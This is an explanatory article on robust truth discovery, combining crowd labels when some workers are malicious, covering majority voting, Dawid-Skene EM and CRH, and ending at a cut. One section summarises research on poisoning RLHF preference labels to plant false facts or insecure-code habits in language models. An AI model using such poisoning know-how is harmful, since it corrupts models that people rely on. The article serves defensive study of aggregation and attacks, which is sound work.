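# Robust truth discovery: combining labels from crowd workers who may be malicious

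## Crowd labels, malicious workers and the idea of truth discovery

Truth discovery is a family of statistical methods for combining conflicting answers to the same questions. Using only the answers, the methods estimate which answer to each question is right and how reliable each contributor is, and they give more weight to the reliable contributors. Researchers have applied them to websites that contradict one another and to crowdsourcing, in which an organisation splits a large job into small tasks and gives these to many people over the internet, often for pay. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* that most of these methods assume every contributor means well, so that wrong answers are ordinary noise. This assumption fails when someone stands to gain from a wrong result.

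The requester is the party that wants the data, and it has a set of items to label or measure, such as photographs or the temperature at various street corners. Workers supply the answers. Each worker is one account, which may be operated by a person, a device or a program. Since any single worker can be wrong, the requester collects several answers per item and merges them into one output, the consensus, which may also be wrong. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) includes experiments on a dataset in which 176 workers judged whether two product names referred to the same product, with three answers for each of 8,315 pairs. Other items call for a number. Fang and colleagues used 700 documents whose sentiment 38 workers had scored from −100 to 100, with ten workers scoring each document.

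### Equal votes and plain averages

For multiple-choice items, the simplest rule is majority voting. If three of five workers label a photograph "cat" and two label it "dog", the consensus is "cat". If there are only two choices and each honest worker is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five honest workers is right on 94% of items. Replacing one of them with a worker who always answers wrongly lowers this to 82%, and replacing two lowers it to 51%, about as good as tossing a coin. With only three workers per item, replacing one lowers the accuracy from 90% to 64%. Tahmasebian and colleagues also found in practice that attacks did more damage to the product data, which had three answers per item, than to a set of tweets with twenty.

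Even a small share of malicious workers can matter, because only the few workers who received an item vote on it. If a tenth of all workers are malicious and the requester assigns items at random, about 27% of three-answer items will have at least one malicious worker. When two malicious workers answer the same item, they decide its label.

For numeric items, the equivalent rule is the mean. Five thermometers that read 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 degrees average 20. If one of the 20s becomes 70, the average rises to 30, even though the other four readings are still sound. Voting limits each worker to one vote, but one worker's effect on a mean grows with the size of the lie, up to any limit the answer form imposes. On the sentiment scale above, with ten answers per document, one worker can shift the mean by up to 20 points.

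Equal weighting can also fail when no source is malicious. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, searched for the height of Mount Everest and found 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet among the top results. A majority vote returns 29,035, the most frequent figure, but according to them the correct one was 29,029, from Wikipedia. The vote misses it because it cannot take into account that one source is more reliable than the rest.

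### Kinds of bad worker

Careless workers are right more often than chance but less often than they could be, because they hurry or lack the knowledge. Random answerers, whom the literature calls spammers, click anything to collect the fee. Consistent liars pick the wrong answer on purpose. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places all three on one scale. In its model, a worker compares two things of quality *r*₁ and *r*₂ and prefers the first with probability σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is the worker's competence. An ideal worker has β = 1. At β = 0 the difference in quality has no effect, and the worker is equally likely to pick either option. At β = −1 the worker picks the worse option as often as the ideal worker picks the better one.

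On two-choice items, a worker who always lies is as informative as an honest one if the requester knows which is which, because reversing the liar's answers recovers the truth. A worker who answers at random provides no information, even if the answers are reversed.

In practice the boundaries are blurry. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reportedly lost their work training OpenAI's models because they had used AI tools to do it. Such workers are taking a shortcut, but their answers need not be random or even bad. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes more generally that any definition of a spammer will include some workers and exclude others. Which workers are excluded can change the resulting labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent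 workers from data on harmful text, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

The workers discussed so far act alone. Colluding workers agree on their answers beforehand, so their mistakes pile up on a single wrong answer instead of scattering over several as independent mistakes do. Duplicate accounts, called Sybil accounts in the literature, have the same effect with less effort, because one party runs them all and doesn't need to recruit anyone. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) demonstrates this on Waze, a navigation app that gathers traffic reports from its users' phones. The paper presents software that looks to the company's servers like ordinary phones, and finds that a large enough group of these "ghost riders" could overwhelm the reports of real drivers.

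### What an attacker wants, has and knows

Here, a malicious worker is one whose answers an attacker chooses in order to change the consensus. Spammers also do harm, but they want the fee and do not care what the consensus is. Tahmasebian and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which are meant to spoil as many answers as possible, from targeted attacks, which are meant to force the answers on selected items and can leave the rest correct. Their example of a targeted attack is a driver who makes Waze show heavy traffic on a road to keep other drivers off it.

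Malicious workers are not always motivated by money. In the Shredder Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran on reassembling shredded documents, a team from the University of California at San Diego (UCSD) had the help of more than 3,600 volunteers. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) reports that coordinated overnight attacks wiped out the team's progress and made it lose the lead. According to the UCSD Jacobs School, somebody signing as "ucsdsaboteur" then emailed the team, writing "I thoroughly enjoyed myself" and describing the attacks and the team's weak security.

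An attacker's main resource is the accounts they control. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add malicious workers but cannot edit honest workers' submissions, which is realistic for an open platform. Tahmasebian and colleagues tested cases with up to 60% malicious workers, though they consider only up to 30% realistic.

Attackers differ more in what they know. In a black-box attack, the malicious workers know only the items they received. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the aggregation method and every other worker's answers, and can calculate which lies will do the most damage. An attacker can sometimes get those answers because, as Fang and colleagues note, some crowd data is public, as when weather stations post their readings on a shared website. Grey-box attackers know something in between, perhaps because they have bribed some of the honest workers or stolen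 their passwords.

### Estimating answers and reliability together

The requester doesn't know which workers are reliable, so it can't easily weight their votes, and it doesn't have the right answers to check the workers against. Truth discovery handles this by alternately estimating the answers and the workers' reliability. The program starts with equal weights and computes a consensus. It scores each worker by how well the worker's answers match that consensus, turns the scores into weights, and computes the consensus again. It repeats the cycle until the answers or the weights stop changing.

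Suppose five workers label ten photographs as cat or dog. A and B are careful, while C, D and E mostly guess. On each of the first nine photographs, at most two of the guessers are wrong, so the majority is always right. A and B match it on all nine, and the guessers match it on four each. The tenth photograph shows a cat, but all three guessers happen to say "dog" and win the vote three to two. Measured against this first consensus, A and B score nine out of ten and the guessers score five. With those scores as weights, "cat" gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 on the tenth photograph and "dog" gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The consensus changes to "cat" because A and B's better record on the other nine photographs gives their votes more weight. In the next round, A and B score ten out of ten and the guessers score four, and after that the labels and scores stop changing.

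Truth discovery methods differ in how they estimate workers' reliability. The Dawid-Skene method estimates a table of error rates for each worker, while CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data) and GTM (the Gaussian truth model) give less weight to workers whose answers are further from the consensus.

The scores, though, measure agreement with a consensus that the workers themselves produced, not with the truth. If C, D and E had been right on the first nine photographs, they would have entered the tenth with perfect records, and "dog" would have remained the answer. In a disguised attack, workers exploit this by answering honestly on most items to earn weight and lying on a chosen few.

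The idea predates online crowds. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of clinicians who disagree about the same patients when no correct assessment is available to check them against. Natural language researchers adopted the approach in the 1990s. A separate line of work began with websites that contradict one another. The bibliography of *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Berti-Equille and Waguih, 2014) includes early papers on conflicting information providers on the web and, from 2009, on sources that copy from each other, a problem similar to collusion. Paid online crowds then gave both lines of work the same kind of data. The 1979 model is still in use. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) tested it for scoring AI systems with up to 40% of the annotators adversarial, and it had the lowest error of the methods compared in several configurations.

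### Manipulated crowds in practice

Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Maryland, got tired of the traffic that Waze was sending down his street during roadworks. According to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, he filed false reports of wrecks and speed traps every rush hour. They had little effect, and within two weeks Waze had shut him out. In California, where he had got the idea, several neighbours would back the same false report to make it more credible. Waze replied that the next ten drivers would report that there was no accident.

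That defence works only if there are ten more drivers. MyNorthwest reported that the artist Simon Weckert walked a small wagon holding 99 phones through Berlin, and within minutes Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a virtually empty street. With hardly anyone else on the street, the wagon supplied nearly all the data. Reweighting answers cannot help on an item that no honest worker has answered.

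Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data. According to internal documents, contributors flooded a programme for training Google's models with gibberish, false information and chatbot text between March 2023 and April 2024. Some contributors whom the company caught reportedly came back by using a VPN to hide where they were connecting from. Scale AI disputes the story and says that it removed spam before anything reached customers.

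### Poisoned preference labels

Much of this labelling work now consists of stating preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare answers written by a language model, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the language model to score well on it. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider the most realistic attacker to be a worker who cannot change the texts and only reports the wrong preference. They proved upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of labels such a worker has to flip to get a chosen result. In the case they analyse, the labels affect the reward model only through a limited number of weighted sums, one for each feature the model uses. When there are far more comparisons than features, many different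 sets of labels lead to the same reward model, and the attacker can pick the set that needs the fewest flips.

Experiments suggest that a small number of malicious labels can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels did so. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with no special access, who can only write prompts and vote the replies up or down. They planted false financial news in a 7-billion-parameter model. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time in a two-option test, compared with 34% without poisoning. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share, so a larger pool of honest feedback gave little protection. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False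 facts then took hold only at very high volumes of poisoned votes, although a habit of writing insecure code carried over readily.

Truth discovery needs several workers to answer the same item, but preference data often has only one answer per item. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, searched for public datasets in which several identifiable workers had judged the same comparisons and found few. PRISM has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 does not include worker identities. MultiPref has four labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Malice is unlikely to explain this disagreement. Some of these comparisons may have no single right answer, in which case a method that marks workers down for departing from the consensus will penalise honest minority taste along with sabotage.

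Shejole and colleagues partly address the shortage of repeated answers. Their method estimates one quality score for each response across all the comparisons in which it appears, so two workers can be checked against each other even if they never judge the same pair. This still requires responses to recur. If each response appears in only one comparison, judged by one worker, a surprising label may come from a bad worker or from a response that really was better, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the data.

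## Dawid-Skene: estimating each worker's error rates with EM

In the cat-and-dog example, each worker had a single score, the share of photographs on which the worker matched the consensus. A single score cannot distinguish between different kinds of mistake. A cautious doctor may spot every sick patient but also call half of the healthy ones sick, while a complacent doctor may recognize every healthy patient but call half of the sick ones healthy. Their overall accuracy can be the same, but a diagnosis of "healthy" is conclusive from the cautious doctor and much weaker evidence from the complacent one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, therefore gave each clinician a separate error rate for each kind of mistake.

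### The confusion matrix

The model describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each answer. The entry in row *k* and column *l* is the probability that the worker answers *l* when the truth is *k*. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct answer, and each row sums to 1.

For yes/no items, two numbers determine the whole matrix. In the notation of *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018), α is the probability that the worker answers "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β is the probability that the worker answers "no" when the truth is "no". (This β is unrelated to the competence parameter in Shejole and colleagues' model.) The cautious doctor has α = 1 and β = 0.5. The model also includes *p*, the share of items whose true answer is "yes", which is the same for all workers.

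Two assumptions keep the model this small. First, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states, a worker's chance of error depends on the item only through its true label, so all photographs of cats are equally hard for a given worker. Second, workers err independently given the true label, so if A gets an item wrong, B is no more likely to get it wrong too. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a "simplified version of reality" that has nonetheless proved very useful. A blurry photograph that misleads everybody violates both assumptions, and an attacker who runs duplicate accounts deliberately violates the second.

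### From error rates to answers, and back

Dawid and Skene used expectation maximization (EM), in each round estimating the correct answers (the E-step) and then each worker's error rates (the M-step).

The E-step takes the current values of α, β and *p* as given and works out, for each item, the probability ω that the true answer is "yes". Because workers err independently, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the individual probabilities. Let *Y* be the probability of the answers received if the truth is "yes": multiply α for every worker who said "yes" and 1 − α for every worker who said "no". Let *N* be their probability if the truth is "no": multiply 1 − β for every "yes" and β for every "no". Bayes' theorem then gives

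ω = *pY* / (*pY* + (1 − *p*)*N*)

Statisticians call ω the posterior probability because it is the probability after seeing the workers' answers. When the procedure ends, the consensus is "yes" for items with ω above 0.5 and "no" for the others.

The M-step goes the other way. If the requester knew the true labels, α would be a simple count: of the true-"yes" items that the worker answered, the fraction on which the worker said "yes". EM has only probabilities, so it counts in fractions. An item with ω = 0.75 counts as three quarters of a "yes" item and one quarter of a "no" item:

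α = (sum of ω over items the worker answered "yes") / (sum of ω over all items the worker answered)

β = (sum of 1 − ω over items the worker answered "no") / (sum of 1 − ω over all items the worker answered)

*p* = average of ω over all items

These fractional counts give the exact solution to the M-step, which finds the parameters that maximise the expected logarithm of the likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the answers received. The part of the expected logarithm that involves one worker's α is *S*₁ ln α + *S*₀ ln(1 − α), where *S*₁ is the sum of ω over the items that the worker answered "yes" and *S*₀ is the sum over those answered "no". Its slope, *S*₁/α − *S*₀/(1 − α), is zero exactly when α = *S*₁/(*S*₁ + *S*₀), which is the formula above. The same argument gives β and *p*.

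### One round by hand

Four workers answer five yes/no items. A and B always agree, D always contradicts them, and C agrees with them on every item except the third. The procedure needs a first guess at ω, which can be the share of "yes" votes.

| Item | A | B | C | D | First ω (share of "yes") | ω after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.96 |
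| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The first guesses add up to 2.5, so *p* = 2.5/5 = 0.5. Worker A said "yes" on items 1, 2 and 3, so α = (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5)/2.5 = 0.8. A said "no" on items 4 and 5, where 1 − ω is 0.75 for each, so β = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. B gave the same answers as A and so has the same rates. The same calculation gives α = 0.6 and β = 0.8 for C, and α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 for D, who is worse than chance on both kinds of item.

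The E-step now computes the posterior for item 3, on which the vote was tied. If the truth is "yes", the four answers have probability *Y* = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2048. If it is "no", they have probability *N* = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0512. With *p* = 0.5, the posterior probability of "yes" is 0.2048/(0.2048 + 0.0512) = 0.8. This breaks the tie in favour of "yes", because one of the two "no" answers came from D, who is estimated to say "no" twice as often when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no".

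A second round pushes the posterior for item 3 above 0.99, which is very confident for an estimate based on five items and twenty answers. The true answer could just as well be "no", with C the best of the four workers.

### What a vote is worth

The products in the E-step hide how much each worker counts. Taking logarithms turns them into a sum. The odds of "yes" are ω/(1 − ω), and their logarithm, the log-odds, is

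ln(ω/(1 − ω)) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + sum over "yes" votes of ln(α/(1 − β)) + sum over "no" votes of ln((1 − α)/β)

Dawid-Skene is therefore a weighted vote. The first term favors the more common label, and each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The consensus is "yes" if the total is above zero. The amounts for the four workers after the first M-step are as follows.

| Worker | α | β | A "yes" adds | A "no" adds |
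|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.69 | −1.10 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.10 | +0.69 |

For item 3, the sum is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. This gives odds of e^1.39 ≈ 4 to 1, or a posterior of 0.8, as before.

A worker who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item has α = β = 0.9. A "yes" from this worker adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and a "no" subtracts the same. For a worker who answers by tossing a coin, α = β = 0.5 and the weight is ln 1 = 0. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of a worker who picks the first of two categories 90% of the time whatever the item. Then α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, so α/(1 − β) is again 1 and the weight is again 0. Random answers like these drop out of the sum, provided that the estimated rates are close to the real ones. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence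 Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, constructed a case in which most of the crowd are spammers. In that case, majority voting fails no matter how many workers the requester adds, while the error of Dawid-Skene shrinks exponentially with the number of workers.

A worker who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. A "yes" from this worker is therefore evidence for "no", as strong as a "no" from an honest worker who is right 90% of the time, and nobody has to flag the worker as a liar first. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that shows how much this helps. When each worker's accuracy *w* is known, the chance of a wrong consensus is at most the product of 2√(*w*(1 − *w*)) over all workers. A worker who guesses at random contributes a factor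 of 1, which leaves the bound unchanged. Workers with *w* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1 each contribute 0.6, so ten liars who are wrong 90% of the time bring the bound down to 0.6%, the same as ten honest workers who are right 90% of the time. However, a requester without known answers can only estimate *w*.

The two columns of amounts also differ from each other, which a single weight per worker could not reproduce. A worker with α = 0.99 and β = 0.5 says "yes" very readily, so their "yes" adds only 0.68, while their "no" subtracts 3.91. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which such differences overturn a majority. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and two mediocre workers choose it while a better one chooses category 2. With category 1 as "yes", the total starts at −1.39 because the category is rare. The two votes for it add 0.63 and 0.77, and the vote against it subtracts 2.08. The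 posterior for category 1 is therefore 0.11, although it won the vote two to one.

A liar's answers are harder to use when there are more than two labels. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) shows that the weight is ln((*L* − 1)*w*/(1 − *w*)) if a worker has the same accuracy *w* on every label and spreads errors evenly over the wrong ones, and all *L* labels are equally common. With five labels, a worker who is right half the time has a positive weight, 1.39, because guessing would succeed only 20% of the time. An answer from a worker who is always wrong rules out one label and leaves four. A liar who follows a fixed scheme, such as answering "dog" for every cat and "fox" for every dog, can be fully decoded, but only with the full confusion matrix.

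### Two solutions that fit equally well

The twenty answers in the worked example fit equally well if D, who looked like a liar for disagreeing with the other three, is the honest worker. This reading swaps the true labels "yes" and "no" and adjusts the parameters to match: *p* becomes 1 − *p*, each worker's new α is the old 1 − β, and the new β is the old 1 − α. A now has α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, D has α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, and the posterior for item 3 is 0.2 instead of 0.8. The swap only exchanges the two products in the E-step for each item, so the likelihood is exactly the same. With five labels there are 120 such relabellings. More data does not help, because the symmetry holds for any set of answers.

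Choosing between the two readings requires an assumption from outside the data. Gao and Zhou run EM for the simple case α = β and then check the average estimated accuracy. If it is above one half, they keep the solution; otherwise, they invert every label and every accuracy. This assumes that the crowd is right more often than not, which is harmless with careless workers but risky with malicious ones, because enough of them can make it false. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial workers the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies", though they saw no sign of adversarial labelling in any data they had collected.

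### Where EM starts decides where it ends

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may not find the highest possible likelihood. It can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimates improves the fit, even though a very different set of estimates would fit better.

EM makes no progress if every ω starts at 0.5. Each worker's α is then the share of items that the worker answered "yes", and β is the share answered "no", so α = 1 − β. Every weight is therefore ln 1 = 0, and the E-step returns 0.5 for every item again. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes this symmetric start as a saddle point, a flat point that is not a peak, and recommends starting from the majority vote with ties broken at random.

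An alternative is to start from the workers instead of the items, giving each worker a nearly diagonal confusion matrix. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) reports that this fitted held-out data consistently better than the best of 30 random starts. It also tends to resolve the relabelling problem, because the search begins close to the solution in which most labels keep their ordinary meaning. Both remedies trust the crowd at the first step. Later rounds correct the remaining errors if the first consensus is mostly right, but if malicious workers control it on many items, EM begins by assigning honest workers high error rates and may never recover.

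EM can also be slow, and Dawid and Skene themselves called it a "slow but sure" way to get the estimates. In the tests reported in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, the ordinary version had not converged on one dataset after 100 rounds. The fast version, which picks the most likely label for each item in each E-step instead of keeping the probabilities, needed at most ten.

### Too few answers per worker

A worker's confusion matrix for *L* labels has *L*(*L* − 1) free parameters, or two for yes/no items and 20 for five labels. A common test dataset of web search results has 15,567 answers from 177 workers on a five-point scale, about 88 per worker. Some labels are rare, so a row of the matrix may be estimated from only a handful of items. Li and Yu note that the full model often overfits small datasets, fitting chance patterns in the sample as well as real worker tendencies.

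The most harmful chance result is a perfect record. Suppose a worker matched the consensus on all three "yes" items answered so far. The estimate of α is then 1, so a single "no" from this worker makes *Y* zero. That answer outweighs those of any number of other workers, unless one of them has an equally absolute record in the other direction. Gao and Zhou point out that EM also gets stuck when an estimated accuracy is exactly 0 or 1. If the accuracy is 1, the E-step treats every answer from this worker as certainly true, and the next M-step estimates the accuracy as 1 again.

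Smoothing removes the trap by adding imaginary answers to the counts. In Bayesian terms, this is a Dirichlet prior, a belief about the error rates before any data arrive. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* in effect adds one answer to each cell of the table. A worker with three "yes" answers out of three then has α = (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8, and one with 98 out of 98 has 0.99. If β equals α for each worker, a "yes" is worth 1.39 from the first and 4.60 from the second. Passonneau and Carpenter add only a fraction of an answer, while Gao and Zhou confine the accuracies to a range that excludes 0 and 1. Smoothing protects against luck, but a malicious worker who first answers 98 items honestly has the same record as the second worker.

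### One number per worker

The other way to handle sparse data is to use a model with fewer parameters. ZenCrowd, a system that Demartini, Difallah and Cudré-Mauroux built to link names in web pages to database entries, describes each worker by a single reliability. For yes/no items this means α = β, which is called the one-coin model to distinguish it from the two-coin model with separate α and β. The M-step of the one-coin model estimates a worker's reliability from all of the worker's answers, as the average probability that they were right.

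This version cannot represent the cautious doctor. It averages the excellent α and the poor β into one middling accuracy, and gives both kinds of answer the same weight. It still treats a consistent liar's answers as evidence for the opposite label, because an accuracy below one half gives a negative weight.

Li and Yu go further and replace the logarithm with the linear weight *Lw* − 1. The two are proportional near the accuracy of pure guessing, so they treat mediocre workers alike. But for yes/no items the linear weight stays between −1 and +1, whereas the logarithm grows without limit as *w* approaches 1, which Li and Yu consider too risky when the estimates are noisy. In their simulations, the simpler rule reached the same final accuracy as EM with much less computation. Limiting the weight also limits how much one trusted account can affect the result, though Li and Yu were concerned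 with noise and did not test attackers.

### A start that does not rely on voting

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) obtains the first estimates without a vote. The idea is simplest in the one-coin case. Two workers with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of items. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1), a product with one factor for each worker. Three workers form three pairs and so give three such products, which are enough to solve for the three accuracies.

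Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their factors are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of A's factor is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the factor is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. This calculation doesn't require guessing any of the true answers. However, the square root could also be negative, which would give A an accuracy of 0.1. This is the relabelling problem again, and Zhang and colleagues settle it as Gao and Zhou do, by reversing all the estimates if their average falls below the accuracy of guessing.

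Comparing workers in pairs is not enough to estimate full confusion matrices, so Zhang and colleagues divide the workers into three groups, average the answers within each, and record how often each combination of labels occurs across the groups. If workers err independently, this three-way table is a sum of simple products, one for each true label, and an algebraic method called tensor decomposition recovers these products. They give each group's average confusion matrix, which the program uses to work out a matrix for each worker as input to EM. To match the products to the labels, the method assumes that each group on average gives the right label more often than any particular wrong one, though individual workers may be arbitrarily inaccurate.

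Zhang and colleagues proved that, under conditions of this kind and with enough workers and items, one round of EM from this start gives close to the best accuracy any method could achieve. On real data, the gain over a majority-vote start was small. The table gives the share of wrong labels in their tests.

| Dataset | Labels | Majority voting | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
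| Bird species | 2 | 24.07% | 11.11% | 10.09% |
| Textual entailment | 2 | 10.31% | 7.12% | 7.12% |
| Document quality | 2 | 34.86% | 30.02% | 29.80% |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 19.58% | 16.66% | 16.89% |
| Web search results | 5 | 26.93% | 15.74% | 15.86% |

Most of the improvement comes from estimating error rates at all. Zhang and colleagues also tried three rival methods, and two of them were wrong on 40% and 49% of the entailment items, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. They suspect that the rivals depend on idealised assumptions that real data do not meet. Their test crowds had no planted attackers, so the two ways of starting EM may not perform as similarly when attackers target the first vote.

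### Are the probabilities right?

Passonneau and Carpenter preferred the model to simple measures of agreement partly because it gives a posterior probability for every label. A requester can use these probabilities to decide which items need another worker or an expert. They are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels with a probability of 0.8 are correct.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested this on 39 datasets with human workers. They grouped items by the aggregator's confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels, and averaged the gaps. Dawid-Skene was typically overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 percentage points. Treating the vote share as a probability was underconfident, with an average gap of 12.0 points, because vote shares understate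 the majority's accuracy. In a very large crowd of independent workers who are each right 70% of the time, about 70% vote for the right label on every item, but the majority is almost never wrong.

Singer and colleagues also proved that the posterior is perfectly calibrated if the model's assumptions hold and its parameters are correct. The overconfidence must therefore come from poor parameter estimates, false assumptions or both. The worked example showed how quickly EM can assign high confidence based on a few answers. Errors shared between workers also inflate confidence, because the sum of log-odds counts the same mistake once for every worker who makes it.

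A standard fix is temperature scaling, which for yes/no items divides every log-odds by a constant *T*. With *T* = 2, a posterior of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Scaling cut the average gap for Dawid-Skene to 5.9 points but barely helped majority voting. Choosing *T* requires some items with known answers. Because *T* is positive, dividing by it never changes the sign of the log-odds, so scaling doesn't correct any wrong consensus labels or change any right ones.

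The workers in such crowds are increasingly language models. On 800 pairs of sentences that people had judged, Dawid-Skene had a calibration gap of 6.8 points, compared with 16.9 for the vote share. When Singer and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs, Dawid-Skene was again overconfident, and its gap was larger than the vote share's.

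## CRH and GTM: weighting workers by distance from the consensus

A confusion matrix needs a short list of possible labels. When workers report temperatures or score documents from −100 to 100, they may all give different numbers, and some errors are larger than others. *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a true temperature of 80°F. A reading of 79 is closer than a reading of 70, but a model that classifies answers only as right or wrong treats the two alike. The paper's method, CRH, therefore scores workers by their distance from the consensus. Bo Zhao and Jiawei Han's GTM (2012) does the same for numbers, using a statistical model of measurement error.

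Suppose four workers measure three items whose true values are 10, 20 and 30. Three of them, A, B and C, are honest but slightly inaccurate. The fourth lies by adding 10 to every value.

| Worker | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 21 | 30 |
| B | 11 | 20 | 29 |
| C | 9 | 20 | 31 |
| Liar | 20 | 30 | 40 |

### The CRH objective

For each worker, let *d* be the total distance between the worker's answers and the consensus, added up over the items that the worker answered. CRH looks for the consensus and the weights *w* that solve

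minimise Σ *w* × *d*, subject to Σ exp(−*w*) = 1

where both sums run over the workers. A heavily weighted worker who is far from the consensus makes the first sum large. Minimising it therefore pulls the consensus towards the workers with high weights and takes weight away from those who remain distant.

Without the constraint, as Li and colleagues point out, the program could lower the sum without limit by making the weights ever more negative. Under the more familiar constraint that weights be non-negative and add up to 1, the program could bring the sum to zero by giving one worker all the weight and adopting that worker's answers as the consensus. The exponential constraint instead requires the values of exp(−weight) to add up to 1 across workers. A weight of 0 contributes the full 1, while a weight of 3 contributes only 0.05. If the program lowers a distant worker's weight, it has to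 raise other weights to keep the total at 1, so several workers still influence the consensus.

### The two updates

CRH alternates between two easier problems, holding the consensus fixed while it solves for the weights and then the reverse.

With the consensus fixed, every *d* is a known number. Write *q* for exp(−*w*), so that *w* = −ln *q*. The task is now to minimise the sum of −*d* ln *q* while the *q*s add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of *q* from one worker to another leaves the sum unchanged, which means that *d*/*q* is the same for every worker. Each *q* is therefore proportional to *d*. Since the *q*s add up to 1, *q* = *d*/*S*, where *S* is the sum of all the workers' distances, and

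*w* = ln(*S*/*d*)

A worker who accounts for half of the total distance gets a weight of 0.69, and one who accounts for 1% of it gets 4.61.

With the weights fixed, the program can solve each item separately. The solution depends on how the requester measures distance:

- With squared distance, the weighted sum of (*x* − *t*)² over the answers *x* is smallest when the consensus *t* is the weighted mean, Σ*wx*/Σ*w*.
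- With absolute distance, moving *t* up a little takes it further from the answers below and closer to the answers above. The best *t* is where the weights on the two sides balance, which is the weighted median.
- For multiple-choice items, the distance can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The sum is then the weight of all the workers who chose something else, so the best label is the winner of a weighted vote.

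Take squared distance and start the example with equal weights. The first consensus is the plain mean of each column, 12.5, 22.75 and 32.5. Worker A's distance is 2.5² + 1.75² + 2.5² = 15.56. B and C are each at 22.06 and the liar is at 165.06, so *S* is 224.75. The weights are ln(224.75/15.56) = 2.67 for A, 2.32 for B and for C, and 0.31 for the liar. Item 1 becomes

(2.67 × 10 + 2.32 × 11 + 2.32 × 9 + 0.31 × 20) / 7.62 ≈ 10.4

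One reweighting has removed most of the error of 2.5, and the liar's share of the total weight has fallen from 25% to 4%.

The weighted median reduces the liar's influence further. With the same four weights, it puts item 1 at exactly 10. If the liar had answered 2,000 instead of 20 and the weights had stayed the same, the weighted mean would have been about 91 and the weighted median still 10. Li and colleagues used the weighted median for numbers in their experiments because squared distance is sensitive to outliers. Fang and colleagues used squared distance when they tested attacks on CRH, so their results apply to the less robust version.

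### Multiple-choice answers as vectors

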